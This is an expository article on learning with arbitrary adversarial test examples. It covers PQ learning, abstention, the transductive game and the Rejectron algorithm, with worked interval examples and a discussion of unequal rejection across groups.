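# Learning with arbitrary adversarial test examples and the option to abstain

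## Why does learning from arbitrary test examples require both abstention and unlabeled test data?

In learning with arbitrary adversarial test examples, a learner trains on labeled examples and must then classify new inputs that may differ from them in any way, whether because an adversary chose them or because conditions changed. No method can guarantee a low error rate if the learner must label every input or must choose its classification rule before seeing the new inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that it is enough to let the learner both abstain on some inputs and see the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before choosing its rule.

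### The standard setting

In binary classification, an unknown target function f gives each input x a label, 0 or 1. The learner receives n independent draws from a training distribution P, with their labels, and picks a classifier h from a class C of candidates as its guess at f. One of the simplest classes is the intervals on a line, where each candidate labels the points between some a and b as 1 and all others as 0.

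The number of examples the learner needs depends on how rich C is. This richness is measured by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the candidates in C can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot give three points the labels 1, 0, 1, since any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

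The setting is realizable if f belongs to C, and agnostic if C may contain no perfect classifier. In the realizable case the learner can run an empirical risk minimizer (ERM), which returns a classifier in C with the fewest errors on the training data, here zero. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε of P makes no errors on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a bad candidate is unlikely to fit a large sample perfectly. This reasoning extends from one candidate to the whole class if C has finite VC dimension d. To reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, a classical result that Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) restate in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*. The error therefore falls roughly like d/n.

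This bound limits the share of P on which h is wrong, but not where those mistakes lie. Their location doesn't matter as long as the test inputs also come from P.

### Test inputs from somewhere else

Under covariate shift, the training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from a different distribution Q, while the labeling rule stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 and is then used on patients with COVID-19. Theorists have often handled this problem by assuming that no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. A classifier with error ε on P then has error at most Mε on Q. If Q gives positive probability to inputs that have zero probability under P, no finite M exists and the bound doesn't apply.

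Robust learning limits how the adversary can change test examples. An example x is drawn from P, and the adversary may replace it with any member of a perturbation set U(x), such as all points within distance γ of x. The learner must be correct whichever member the adversary picks. In work on images, U(x) usually contains images that differ from x too slightly for a person to notice.

People who post banned images have no reason to keep their changes subtle. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo for pornographic advertisements altered to evade automatic filters, and confirmed more than 4,000. The advertisers had blurred the pictures, added noise or texture, or turned them gray to defeat detectors that rely on skin color. Any viewer could see the changes and still recognize the content.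 Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors in the study, which came from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. The search kept only images that had already evaded at least one of the four, so this rate doesn't apply to altered images in general, but it does show that conspicuous changes can evade detectors.

Drawing a large colored rectangle across a picture moves it more than a small distance γ from the original. Enlarging U(x) could cover rectangles and blurs, but only the kinds that someone had thought of beforehand. A scan that shows a new disease is not an altered version of an earlier scan. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore drop U(x) and let the test inputs be anything.

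### A learner that must always answer

Suppose that P puts all its weight on a single point x₀, so that the training data are n copies of the same labeled point. Let Q put all its weight on another point x₁, and let C contain two candidates for f that agree at x₀ and differ at x₁. The training data are identical in the two cases, so the learner gives x₁ the same label in both, and in one of them its test error is 100%. Tossing a coin only lowers the expected error to 50%. Unlabeled test data show that Q sits on x₁ but not how x₁ should be labeled, so the learner must be able to abstain to avoid these errors.

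Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give a less extreme example. Each candidate classifier splits the plane by a line through the origin and gives the two sides opposite labels. P is uniform over two opposite points, u and −u. Q is uniform over these and two further opposite points, v and −v. The labels of ±u do not determine the labels of ±v, so the learner should label ±u and reject ±v, which make up half of the test distribution. No learner can therefore guarantee both few errors and a low rejection rate on Q. Rejection still needs some limit, because a learner that rejects everything makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues limit rejection on P instead, requiring that the learner seldom reject ordinary inputs.

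A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers; outside S it abstains. In 1957, Chow designed a character recognizer with one output channel for each character and another for rejection, and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, later adopted the name "selective classifier", which is now common.

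Chow's recognizer uses the probabilities of signal and noise, and rejects a character when those probabilities don't identify it clearly enough. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, where a model abstains because the input is too unlike the training data. They include deliberately misleading inputs as a source of novelty. The points x₁ and ±v require novelty rejection.

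### A rule for abstaining that is fixed in advance

Abstention is not enough if the learner uses only the training data to choose both h and S, the set of inputs on which it trusts h and does not abstain. If S contains even one input x on which h is wrong, an adversary who finds x can fill the whole test set with copies of it. The learner then answers and mislabels every test example, although h may be wrong on only a tiny share of P.

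Rejecting novel inputs does not solve the problem, because x may lie among the training data. The failure can also occur without an adversary. Scans that show a new disease may each look normal, and only the appearance of so many similar ones at once is suspicious. Fixed filters have also failed in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 bypassed all ten of the proposed adversarial-example detectors they tested.

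The remaining alternative is to choose S so cautiously that h makes no mistakes in it. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) defines such a learner. It outputs a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Every "Yes" or "No" must be correct, and with high probability the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. The paper's method keeps every candidate that fits the data and answers "Yes" or "No" only where they all agree. Since f is one of these candidates, a unanimous answer is correct. Such a learner would withstand any test set without seeing it first.

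A learner that may never err can be forced to reject almost everything, including examples drawn from P. Suppose again that the classifiers are intervals, that P is uniform between 0 and 1, and that all n training labels are 0. Any point outside the training set lies in an interval short enough to contain no training point, so some classifiers consistent with the training data label it 1 and others label it 0. The learner must therefore reject every point except the n training points, which means it rejects a fresh draw from P with probability 1. If it instead answers 0 in the gaps between training points, it can be wrong on every test example, because the true f may be a tiny interval inside one of those gaps and an adversary who knows f can put every test example there.

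Kivinen found in 1990 that reliable learning of rectangles takes exponentially many examples even when P is uniform. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite sample is enough for arbitrary distributions. Hopkins and colleagues show that for linear separators, with inputs spread uniformly over a ball in m dimensions, the number of examples grows like (1/ε)^((m + 1)/2). In nine dimensions this is (1/ε)^5, compared with 1/ε for ordinary learning. According to Hopkins and colleagues, most researchers had given up reliable learning by the early 1990s in favor of the ordinary model, which tolerates a few errors.

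So if a learner fixes a selective classifier before seeing the test inputs, the classifier either contains a mistake that the adversary can repeat many times or, even for classes as simple as intervals, may have to reject nearly everything. The learner can avoid this by choosing S after seeing the test inputs.

### What the unlabeled test set adds

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with the interval problem. The training points divide the line into gaps. If all the training labels are 0, the true interval must lie inside a single gap, but the learner does not know which one. The learner picks a number k, rejects every gap that holds more than k test examples, and answers 0 everywhere else. It then makes at most k mistakes on the test set, whichever test examples the adversary chooses. If some training labels are 1, the learner rejects the two gaps where the label changes and makes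 no mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, all labeled 0, and 1,000 test examples, with k = 18. If an adversary repeats one error a thousand times, all thousand points fall into one gap, and the learner rejects them. The adversary can get at most 18 errors through, which is 1.8% of the test set. If the test examples instead come from the same continuous distribution as the training examples, the learner rejects a gap only if 19 test examples appear in a row when all 2,000 points are sorted. The chance of that happening anywhere on the line is below 0.4%. An adversary can still cause unaltered inputs in a harmless gap to be rejected by crowding that gap with test examples.

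When many test inputs fall in a region with few training examples, each input may look normal on its own. The learner detects the attack by comparing the training inputs with the test inputs, so it needs the unlabeled test data, and a better measure of its own confidence would not be enough.

Some systems classify in batches, so they have the unlabeled test inputs before they must answer. When a system must answer at once, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that rejection can still be useful in retrospect. For example, a site might rerun its image detector each day, send the rejected images to human inspectors and block some of them, though late. The problem would be much easier if the operator could label a sample of test inputs, but privacy can rule that out, for instance when the training data are public messages and the test data include private ones.

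### How the two ideas came together

Transduction means predicting labels for a given set of test inputs without first looking for a rule that covers all future ones. Vladimir Vapnik did the most to develop it. In *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, Chapelle et al. (1999) found that predicting the labels directly can be more accurate than estimating the whole function first. Work in this tradition generally assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. In that case, the learner doesn't need a separate source of unlabeled inputs, because it can make its own by ignoring the labels on part of its training data.

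Researchers on covariate shift did use unlabeled inputs from Q, but they required the learner to answer on every input. Ben David, Lu and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), proved that assuming the labeling rule stays the same from training to test is not enough by itself for a guarantee. They also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. It can greatly improve results on one task and seriously harm them on another, although the learner's data look the same for both.

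*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes the much stronger assumptions that P and Q are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the test task. Even so, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the domain gets larger. Most of these can be unlabeled inputs from Q, and in some settings the learner then needs only the usual number of labeled examples for the VC dimension. Unlabeled test inputs therefore provably help a learner that must always answer, but it still needs more examples as the domain grows.

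Research on abstention had nearly always assumed that P and Q were equal, except in work on learners that receive an arbitrary sequence of examples one at a time, with immediate feedback. Goldwasser and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to let a selective classifier use unlabeled inputs from a Q that differs from P. They obtained low error on Q and a low rejection rate on P for every class of finite VC dimension and any P and Q. No such guarantee existed before, even for intervals. The rate is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is slower than the usual d/n.

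Kalai and Kanade call both abstention and unlabeled test data "provably necessary", and the point has held up. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies learners that imitate an expert's actions, starts from the same choice under arbitrary shift between making structural assumptions and letting the learner decline to act in some situations.

### The labeling rule must not change

This all assumes that f is the same in training and at test time. Goldwasser and colleagues defend the assumption using the example of detecting illegal images. Under United States law, they write, whether an image is illegal depends on the image alone, so a spammer can change the image but not the rule. If the legislature amends the law after training, f changes and the assumption fails.

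Neither abstention nor unlabeled data helps if the labeling rule changes between training and test. Suppose that Q equals P and that every label flips. The test inputs look just like the training inputs, so the learner has no reason to reject any of them, and it must answer nearly all of them because it can reject only a few ordinary inputs. Nearly all its answers are then wrong. Smaller changes in the rule cause proportionately less harm. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a number λ to describe the relation between training and test labels, and without test labels no learner can avoid a test error that depends on λ.

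## What exactly is guaranteed, and against which adversary?

With the labeling rule f fixed, Goldwasser and colleagues state their guarantee in two forms, and the same algorithm achieves both. In PQ learning, the test inputs are random draws from a distribution Q, and the guarantee extends to future draws from Q. In the transductive game, an adversary who knows the learner's classifier picks every test input, and the guarantee covers only those inputs.

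### PQ learning

The learner receives n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled examples from Q. It outputs a selective classifier, made up of h and S. Two numbers measure the result:

- rej_P, the rejection rate on P, is the probability that a draw from P falls outside S.
- err_Q, the test error on Q, is the probability that a draw from Q falls inside S and h mislabels it.

A learner achieves PQ learning of a class C, at levels ε and δ with n examples, if for every P, every Q and every f in C

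Pr[rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the training and test examples. For the full definition, the algorithm must also run in polynomial time and reach any ε and δ with a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Later papers vary the form slightly. Kalai and Kanade require each of the two numbers to be at most ε, which changes the total by at most a factor of two. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits, ε for errors and η for rejections, so a user who is more concerned about errors can accept more rejections. Its learner's task is also easier because it only has to work for one training distribution known in advance, such as a Gaussian.

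Test error is the fraction of all test examples, including the rejected ones, that the learner mislabels. If S contains only 2% of Q and h mislabels half of that, the test error is 1%, although half of the learner's answers are wrong. A low test error therefore means few wrong answers in the test set as a whole, but it doesn't make any particular answer likely to be right.

The adversary in PQ learning may choose Q with full knowledge of P, f and the algorithm, but must do so before the learner draws its training examples. This excludes an attacker who studies h, finds a mistake and repeats it, but the transductive game allows such an attacker.

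### The transductive game

The game has four moves.

1. The learner draws n training examples from P, receives their labels and fixes h.
2. Nature draws n honest test examples from P, written z.
3. The adversary, who sees the training examples, z, f, h and the learner's code, replaces any number of the honest examples with inputs of any kind. The result is the test set.
4. The learner sees the test set, without labels and without knowing which examples the adversary replaced, and chooses S.

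The learner's loss is the share of the test set that it answers and mislabels, plus the share of the honest examples z that fall outside S, the set of inputs it answers. The learner never sees z, but to keep its loss low, S must contain nearly all of z, including the examples that the adversary removed.

Rejection is measured on z rather than on P because a learner could otherwise satisfy the guarantee without answering any test input. Suppose that P is uniform over trillions of inputs. A learner could reject exactly the n inputs in the test set and answer everywhere else. It would make no test errors, and its rejection rate on P would be practically zero. Measuring rejection on z rules this out, because if the adversary changes nothing, the test set is z and the learner has rejected all of it. PQ learning doesn't have this problem because it measures errors on future draws from Q.

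The adversary has unlimited computing power and is "white-box", meaning that it can look inside h instead of only querying it. It submits the test set before the learner chooses S, but it can predict S because the algorithms of Goldwasser and colleagues are deterministic, so the same training and test examples always lead to the same S. An adversary who has the code can work out which inputs the learner would reject in each test set it considers, and then submit the most damaging test set.

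With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws of the training examples and z, no test set pushes the errors or the rejections above their limits, so being able to predict S doesn't help the adversary. In the interval problem, for example, knowing k gains the adversary no more than the k errors already allowed for. A conference reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues still thought this adversary too weak. The reviewer argued that an attacker who can see h could presumably see S as well and pick test inputs from inside it, which would force the learner to revise S and start an arms race. But the learner chooses S after seeing the test set, so the adversary cannot change the test set while keeping S fixed. If it finds a mistake inside S and submits a thousand copies, the learner chooses a new S with those copies in view.

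The adversary cannot change f or mislabel training examples. It may add correctly labeled training examples, since these only rule out more of the wrong candidates for f. It cannot send more inputs after the learner has chosen S, so the learner has to choose S again for each new batch.

PQ learning covers later inputs only if they come from the same Q. Goldwasser and colleagues say the analysis could be extended to an adversary who chooses Q after seeing h, though even writing down the probabilities becomes cumbersome.

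### Why the limit on rejection applies to P

The guarantee cannot limit rejection under Q, as the example with the points ±v showed, even though such a limit would seem more natural because those are the inputs that need labels. Counting each abstention on Q as a fixed loss would not help, because no learner could keep the total loss low for every Q.

The learner should reject the entire test set if the adversary replaces all the honest examples with copies of one unfamiliar image whose label the training data don't determine. It isn't penalized for this as long as S still contains the honest examples that were replaced.

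A limit on the rejection rate on P is also easy to check, because the operator can set aside some training examples and count how many fall outside S. The operator can estimate the rejection rate on Q the same way, using spare test inputs. Neither count needs labels, but measuring the test error does, so the operator has to rely on the theorem for that.

Where P and Q overlap, limiting rejection on P also limits rejection on Q. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an example in which P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1. Any part of the interval from 0 to 1 is twice as likely under Q as under P. A learner that rejects at most 1% of P can therefore reject at most 2% of Q, even though the test data cover only half of P's range.

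### From rejection on P to rejection on Q

Two inequalities make this connection general. The first uses the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all inputs x that are more likely under Q than under P. (Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the inputs are countable, so that such sums make sense.) The distance is 0 if P and Q are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. It is also the smallest probability with which one must alter a draw from P to turn it into a draw from Q. The inequality is

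rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

To prove this, we can draw x from P and alter it with probability TV(P, Q) so that the result is a draw from Q. If the result lies outside S, then either x was already outside S or x was altered. These events have probabilities rej_P and TV(P, Q), so the chance of rejecting a draw from Q is at most rej_P + TV(P, Q).

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, interpret this as a guarantee that abstention grows only in proportion to the shift. Earlier TDS learners accept or refuse a test set as a whole, so they could refuse everything after a tiny shift. For well-behaved training distributions such as Gaussians, Goel and colleagues' procedure also rejects at most α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of P itself, where the user picks α between 0 and 1. A smaller α means the procedure rejects fewer inputs from P but controls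 the remaining test inputs less tightly.

The second inequality concerns only those test inputs that are not too much more common under Q than under P. For any number Λ ≥ 0,

Pr over Q [x is outside S and Q(x) ≤ ΛP(x)] ≤ Λ · rej_P.

The left side is the sum of Q(x) over the rejected inputs with Q(x) ≤ ΛP(x). Replacing each Q(x) with ΛP(x) cannot decrease the sum, and the new sum is at most Λ · rej_P, where rej_P is the probability of all rejected inputs under P. In the example with the two ranges, Λ is 2. If rej_P is zero, the learner answers on every test input that P could have produced.

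In the transductive game, the fraction of examples the adversary replaced takes the place of the total variation distance. The learner rejects a fraction of the test set that is at most the fraction replaced plus the fraction of z outside S.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a false rejection as the rejection of a test example that the adversary left unmodified. Every such example is a member of z outside S, so false rejections cannot outnumber the members of z outside S. If there are 1,000 test examples, the adversary replaces 300 and 2% of z lies outside S, then the learner rejects at most 320 examples, of which at most 20 are false rejections. An adversary can crowd a harmless region to get its neighbors rejected, as in the interval problem, but the number of false rejections stays within this limit.

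### A new species of mushroom

Total variation distance can greatly exaggerate how much a learner needs to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a system that labels pictures of mushrooms as edible or not. The training distribution P is uniform over species 1 to 100, and the test distribution Q is uniform over species 0 to 9, so only species 0 is new.

Species 0 has probability 0.1 under Q and 0 under P. Each of species 1 to 9 has probability 0.1 under Q and 0.01 under P. The total variation distance is therefore 0.1 + 9 × 0.09 = 0.91. If a learner rejects nothing from P, the first inequality guarantees only that it rejects at most 91% of Q. But such a learner answers on all of species 1 to 100, so it can reject only species 0, which makes up 10% of Q.

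Most of the distance comes from familiar species that have become more common, which alone is no reason to abstain. The second inequality, with Λ = 10, separates this effect from the contribution of species 0. If the learner wrongly rejects one of the hundred known species, rej_P is 0.01. The rejection rate on Q is then at most 0.1 for species 0 plus 10 × 0.01 for the known species, or 20%.

### The ideal set

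A learner that knew P and Q exactly could choose S by comparing them. It would answer on

S* = {x : Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε}

and reject every input that is more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. For the mushrooms, with ε = 0.1, S* consists of species 1 to 100.

This choice keeps both numbers low. Outside S*, P(x) is less than εQ(x), and summing over those inputs gives a rejection rate on P of at most ε. Inside S*, each input that h mislabels has Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε, so the test error on Q is at most the error of h on P divided by ε. If h has error ε² on P, the test error is at most ε, and the rejection rate and test error add up to at most 2ε. For example, if ε is 5% and h has an error of 0.25% on P, the total is at most 10%. Ordinary learning reaches error ε² with roughly d/ε² examples, so with n examples ε is about √(d/n). This is the same order as the rate that Goldwasser and colleagues obtain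 without knowing P or Q.

S* also rejects at least as much of Q as any set S that rejects no more of P than S* does. This is because εQ(x) − P(x) is positive exactly for the inputs outside S*, so no other choice of rejected inputs gives a larger total of εQ(x) − P(x). If S rejected more of Q and no more of P, its total would be larger, which is impossible. For the mushrooms, this gives the correct figure of 10%.

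A real learner has only samples, and in general it cannot estimate S* from them. For example, with a trillion possible inputs, P and Q might both be uniform over all of them, in which case S* contains every input. Or the inputs might be split at random into two equal halves, with P uniform over one and Q uniform over the other, in which case S* excludes every test input. To rule out the second case, the learner would have to find the same input in both samples.

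By the birthday paradox, repeats become likely when the number of random draws is around the square root of the number of possible values. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and with a trillion possible inputs, a repeat becomes likely after on the order of a million draws. With 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 5,000 in either case. So the learner almost always receives 20,000 different inputs in no particular pattern, and it cannot tell whether S* contains all of the test set or none of it.

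PQ learning is still possible because the learner only has to abstain on inputs where h may be wrong. It doesn't need to know S* to do this, since the class C limits where those inputs can be. If all classifiers in C that fit the training data agree on every input in Q's half, the learner can safely answer there even though P assigns no probability to it.

Comparing whole regions also avoids the problem of repeats, because a learner can estimate the probability of a large region from a modest sample even if no single input recurs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner divides the inputs into regions and rejects those whose probability under P is at most ε times their probability under Q. The rejected regions have total probability at most ε under P, by the same sum as for S*. The difficulty is finding suitable regions.

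### One classifier for several test distributions

The definition of PQ learning doesn't require h to be accurate on P. If Q doesn't overlap with P, a learner could satisfy the definition even if h misclassifies inputs from P. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by mixing examples from P into the test data, and the same method protects against several test distributions at once.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own scans, which follow distribution P, and wants to use it in nine others, whose scans follow distributions Q₁ to Q₉. For each test example, the learner picks one of the ten hospitals at random and takes an unlabeled scan from it, so the test sample follows the average of the ten distributions. The errors at the ten hospitals add up to exactly ten times the error on this mixture. If the learner keeps the rejection rate on P plus the error on the mixture to at most 0.5%,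 then the ten errors plus the rejection rate on P total at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

Covering k further distributions requires a target of ε/(k + 1). At a rate of √(d/n), a target ten times stricter requires roughly a hundred times as many examples. In return, a single selective classifier is safe for every distribution in the mixture and is as accurate on P as an ordinary classifier would have to be. The guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside the mixture, such as scans from a hospital that contributed none.

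### Unequal abstention across groups of people

The rejection rate on P is an average, so it can be low even when an entire group is rejected. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training distribution P and 30% of the test distribution Q, and its members otherwise look the same in both. Each member is 30 times as likely under Q as under P. With ε = 5%, the ideal set excludes any input that is more than 20 times as likely under Q, so it excludes the whole group. The rejection rate on P is only 1%, well within the limit, but 30% of the people in the test data get no answer.

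Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the training data under-represent a group. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found in 2018 that commercial programs for inferring gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the developers had trained them on light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting a more diverse training sample, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all. One reviewer had argued that relying on abstention merely to save the cost of labeling would be unethical. Abstention can spare an under-represented group some harmful misclassifications, but it can also withhold labels that would have been correct, or single out people who would rather remain anonymous.

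Research on ordinary selective classifiers, which abstain when their confidence is low, supports the concern. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstention generally raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. Abstention can still work well for models that are equally accurate on all groups without it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls abstention "far from a neutral fix", because uncertain predictions are concentrated in under-represented groups. When a model hands those cases to a person, members of these groups more often get a decision made without the model's help.

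## How does the algorithm decide what to reject?

Rejectron, the main algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, first fits an ordinary classifier h to the training data. It then searches C for another classifier c that agrees with h on every training point but disagrees with it on many test points. The training data give no basis for choosing between the two, so Rejectron rejects every input on which they disagree. It repeats the search on the test points it still accepts, and stops when no such c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test set.

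The search works because the true labeling rule f is in C and fits the training data. The classifier h makes a mistake wherever it disagrees with f. The learner cannot identify f, but if no classifier in C that fits the training data disagrees with h on more than 5% of the test set, then f doesn't either, so h mislabels at most 5% of it.

### The steps of Rejectron

The algorithm takes n labeled training examples, n unlabeled test examples, the number ε and a weight Λ, normally n + 1.

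1. Run the ERM on the labeled training examples to obtain h. Accept all inputs for now.
2. Find the classifier c in C with the highest score. The score is the share of test points that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training points on which they disagree.
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop. Return h together with the set S of inputs that are still accepted.
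4. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 applies to all possible inputs, including those in neither sample. Rejectron keeps the classifiers c₁, ..., c_T that it found, and S is the set of inputs to which h and all of them give the same label. To handle a new input, the learner runs these T + 1 classifiers and answers only if they all agree.

Rivest and Sloan's learner also required unanimity, but among all the classifiers in C that fit the data, so it could end up rejecting nearly everything. Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect only a few test points, which keeps its list of classifiers short. One conference reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues noted that Rejectron resembles older disagreement-based methods, such as those in active learning, where a learner requests the label of an example when plausible classifiers disagree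 about it.

### Why Λ is n + 1

Suppose c differs from h on a single training point. That point is 1/n of the training set, so the disagreement lowers the score by Λ/n = (n + 1)/n, which is slightly more than 1. Even if c disagrees with h on every test point, it gains only 1, so its score is negative, whereas h, which is also in C, scores 0.

The chosen c thus always agrees with h on the whole training set, so Rejectron never rejects a training point. It seldom rejects ordinary inputs either, because they come from the same distribution as the training points. If an adversary adds correctly labeled training examples, Λ must exceed the new number of training examples to ensure that Rejectron still rejects none of them.

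A smaller Λ lets c disagree with h on some training points, which helps when labels are noisy. The later filter of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also rejects in rounds and has a similar tolerance, since each round may remove some of the training distribution as long as it removes disproportionately more of the test distribution.

### Finding c with one ERM call

C may contain infinitely many classifiers, so the learner cannot score them one by one. Goldwasser and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary training problem by building an artificial dataset. It contains

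- Λ copies of each training point, with the label that h gives it, and
- one copy of each accepted test point, with the opposite of the label that h gives it.

They then run the ERM on this dataset, and the classifier it returns has the highest score.

To see why, let A be the number of accepted test points. Suppose c disagrees with h on a of them and on b training points. On the copies of training points, c makes Λb errors. On the test points it makes A − a errors, because the flipped labels count c as correct exactly where it disagrees with h. The total is

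Λb + A − a = A − n · score(c),

since the score is a/n − Λb/n. A does not change within a round, so the classifier with the fewest errors is the one with the highest score.

The algorithm flips the labels only to reward disagreement with h, not to guess the true labels. Repeating the training points many times confines that disagreement to places where no training data contradicts it.

The dataset can have up to n(n + 2) entries, or about 100 million for n = 10,000. If the ERM accepts weighted examples, 2n entries are enough, as Kalai and Kanade note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021; OOD means "out of distribution"). They call the procedure FLIP and extend it to learners that abstain at random by weighting each flipped test point in proportion to the probability that the learner answers on it.

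This ERM is harder to compute than the one that produced h. Some classifier in C fits the real training data perfectly, but usually none fits the artificial data perfectly, so the ERM must find the best imperfect one. Even for classes as simple as disjunctions, which output 1 if any of certain features is present, this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. In practice, one can substitute a standard training method, such as one for neural networks, but the guarantee then no longer strictly applies.

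### Why there are at most 1/ε rounds

Rejectron rejects inputs only when the score of c exceeds ε. Disagreement on training points can only lower the score, so c must disagree with h on accepted points that make up more than a fraction ε of the whole test set. Rejectron then rejects all these points, and it can reject each point only once. After T such rounds, it has rejected more than a fraction Tε of the test set. This fraction cannot exceed 1, so T is less than 1/ε. The run ends after one more search, which finds no c with a score above ε.

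The transductive theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues sets ε at about 7.6% for intervals with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and a 1% chance of failure. Rejectron then rejects points in at most 13 rounds. Each round takes one ERM call and at most 10,000 evaluations of the new classifier to find which test points the round removes.

A smaller ε allows fewer errors but may require a longer list of classifiers. Each added classifier can cause the learner to reject more ordinary inputs.

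### An example with intervals

Suppose there are 20 training points on a line, all labeled 0, and 20 test points, with ε = 0.2. C contains all intervals, including the empty one, which labels everything 0. The training points cut the line into 21 gaps, counting the two ends. The test points fall in seven of these gaps, which hold 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of them. A single training point separates the gaps with 6 and 4.

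Many intervals make no errors on the training data. Suppose the ERM returns the empty interval as h. Since Λ is 21, the artificial dataset has 420 copies of training points labeled 0 and 20 test points labeled 1. Some candidates for c compare as follows.

| Candidate c | Training points inside | Test points inside | Errors on the 440 examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty interval | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
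| Interval covering the 4 test points | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Interval covering the 6 test points | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Interval covering both groups | 1 | 10 | 31 | −0.55 |

An interval that covers both groups also contains the training point between them, which lowers the score more than the additional test points raise it. The best candidate covers the group of 6. Its score of 0.3 is above ε, so Rejectron rejects everything inside that interval.

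In the second round, 14 test points remain. The best candidate covers the group of 4 and scores 4/20 = 0.2. This is not above ε, so Rejectron stops and labels all 14 points 0.

The true interval must lie within a single gap. If it lies in the gap with 6 test points, Rejectron has already rejected all of them. Any other gap holds at most 4, so at most 4 of the 20 test points receive a wrong answer, a test error of at most 20%. When h is the empty interval, Rejectron reproduces the gap rule from the earlier interval problem, with k = εn = 4.

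This limit on errors holds for any sample size, but the limit on rejection holds only with far more data. Even if all 40 points came from the same distribution, some gap would contain 6 or more test points about one time in five.

The result also depends on which h the ERM returns. Suppose h is instead a short interval covering one of the groups of 3. A candidate that covers the group of 6 now disagrees with h on both groups, because it labels the 6 points 1 and the 3 points 0. It scores 9/20 = 0.45, and Rejectron rejects 9 points instead of 6. The next candidate again scores 0.2, so the limit of 4 errors still holds.

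If some training labels are 1, Rejectron can need two rounds to reject the test points in a single gap. Suppose 12 of the 20 test points lie in the gap between a training point labeled 0 and the first one labeled 1, and the other 8 lie where the training data determine the label. The left end of h falls inside this gap, with 7 test points to its left and 5 to its right. A candidate can move that end left or right, but not both. The best candidate moves it left and disagrees with h on 7 points, for a score of 0.35. In the next round, a candidate that moves it right disagrees on the other 5, for a score of 0.25. Rejectron has then rejected all 12 uncertain points, and it labels the remaining 8 correctly.

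### Why it is not enough to separate training points from test points

A simpler idea is to train a classifier in C to tell training points from test points and to reject whatever clearly looks like a test point. This rejects few ordinary inputs, because the rejected region contains few or no training points. However, a classifier in C may be unable to isolate the test points on which h is wrong.

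Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with halfspaces, which split the plane with a straight line and give the two sides opposite labels. In their figure, one group of test points lies far from all the training data. A line can separate this group from the training data, so the simple method rejects it. The figure also shows a dense cluster of test points near the boundary between the two classes. These points are close to negative training points but might all be positive. No line puts the cluster on one side and all the training points on the other.

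The same thing happens on a number line, where a halfspace is everything to one side of a cut. Suppose the negative training points lie at −1 and below, the positive ones lie at 1 and above, and an adversary puts a cluster of test points at −0.5. The cluster has training points on both sides, so no single cut can isolate it. If h cuts at 0, it labels the cluster negative. A classifier c that cuts at −0.7 agrees with h on all the training points but labels the cluster positive. The two disagree only between −0.7 and 0, which is the region Rejectron rejects.

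Two decision boundaries can isolate a region that one cannot. In the plane, two slightly different lines classify points differently in the narrow wedges between them, and a wedge can extend into the middle of the training data without containing any training points.

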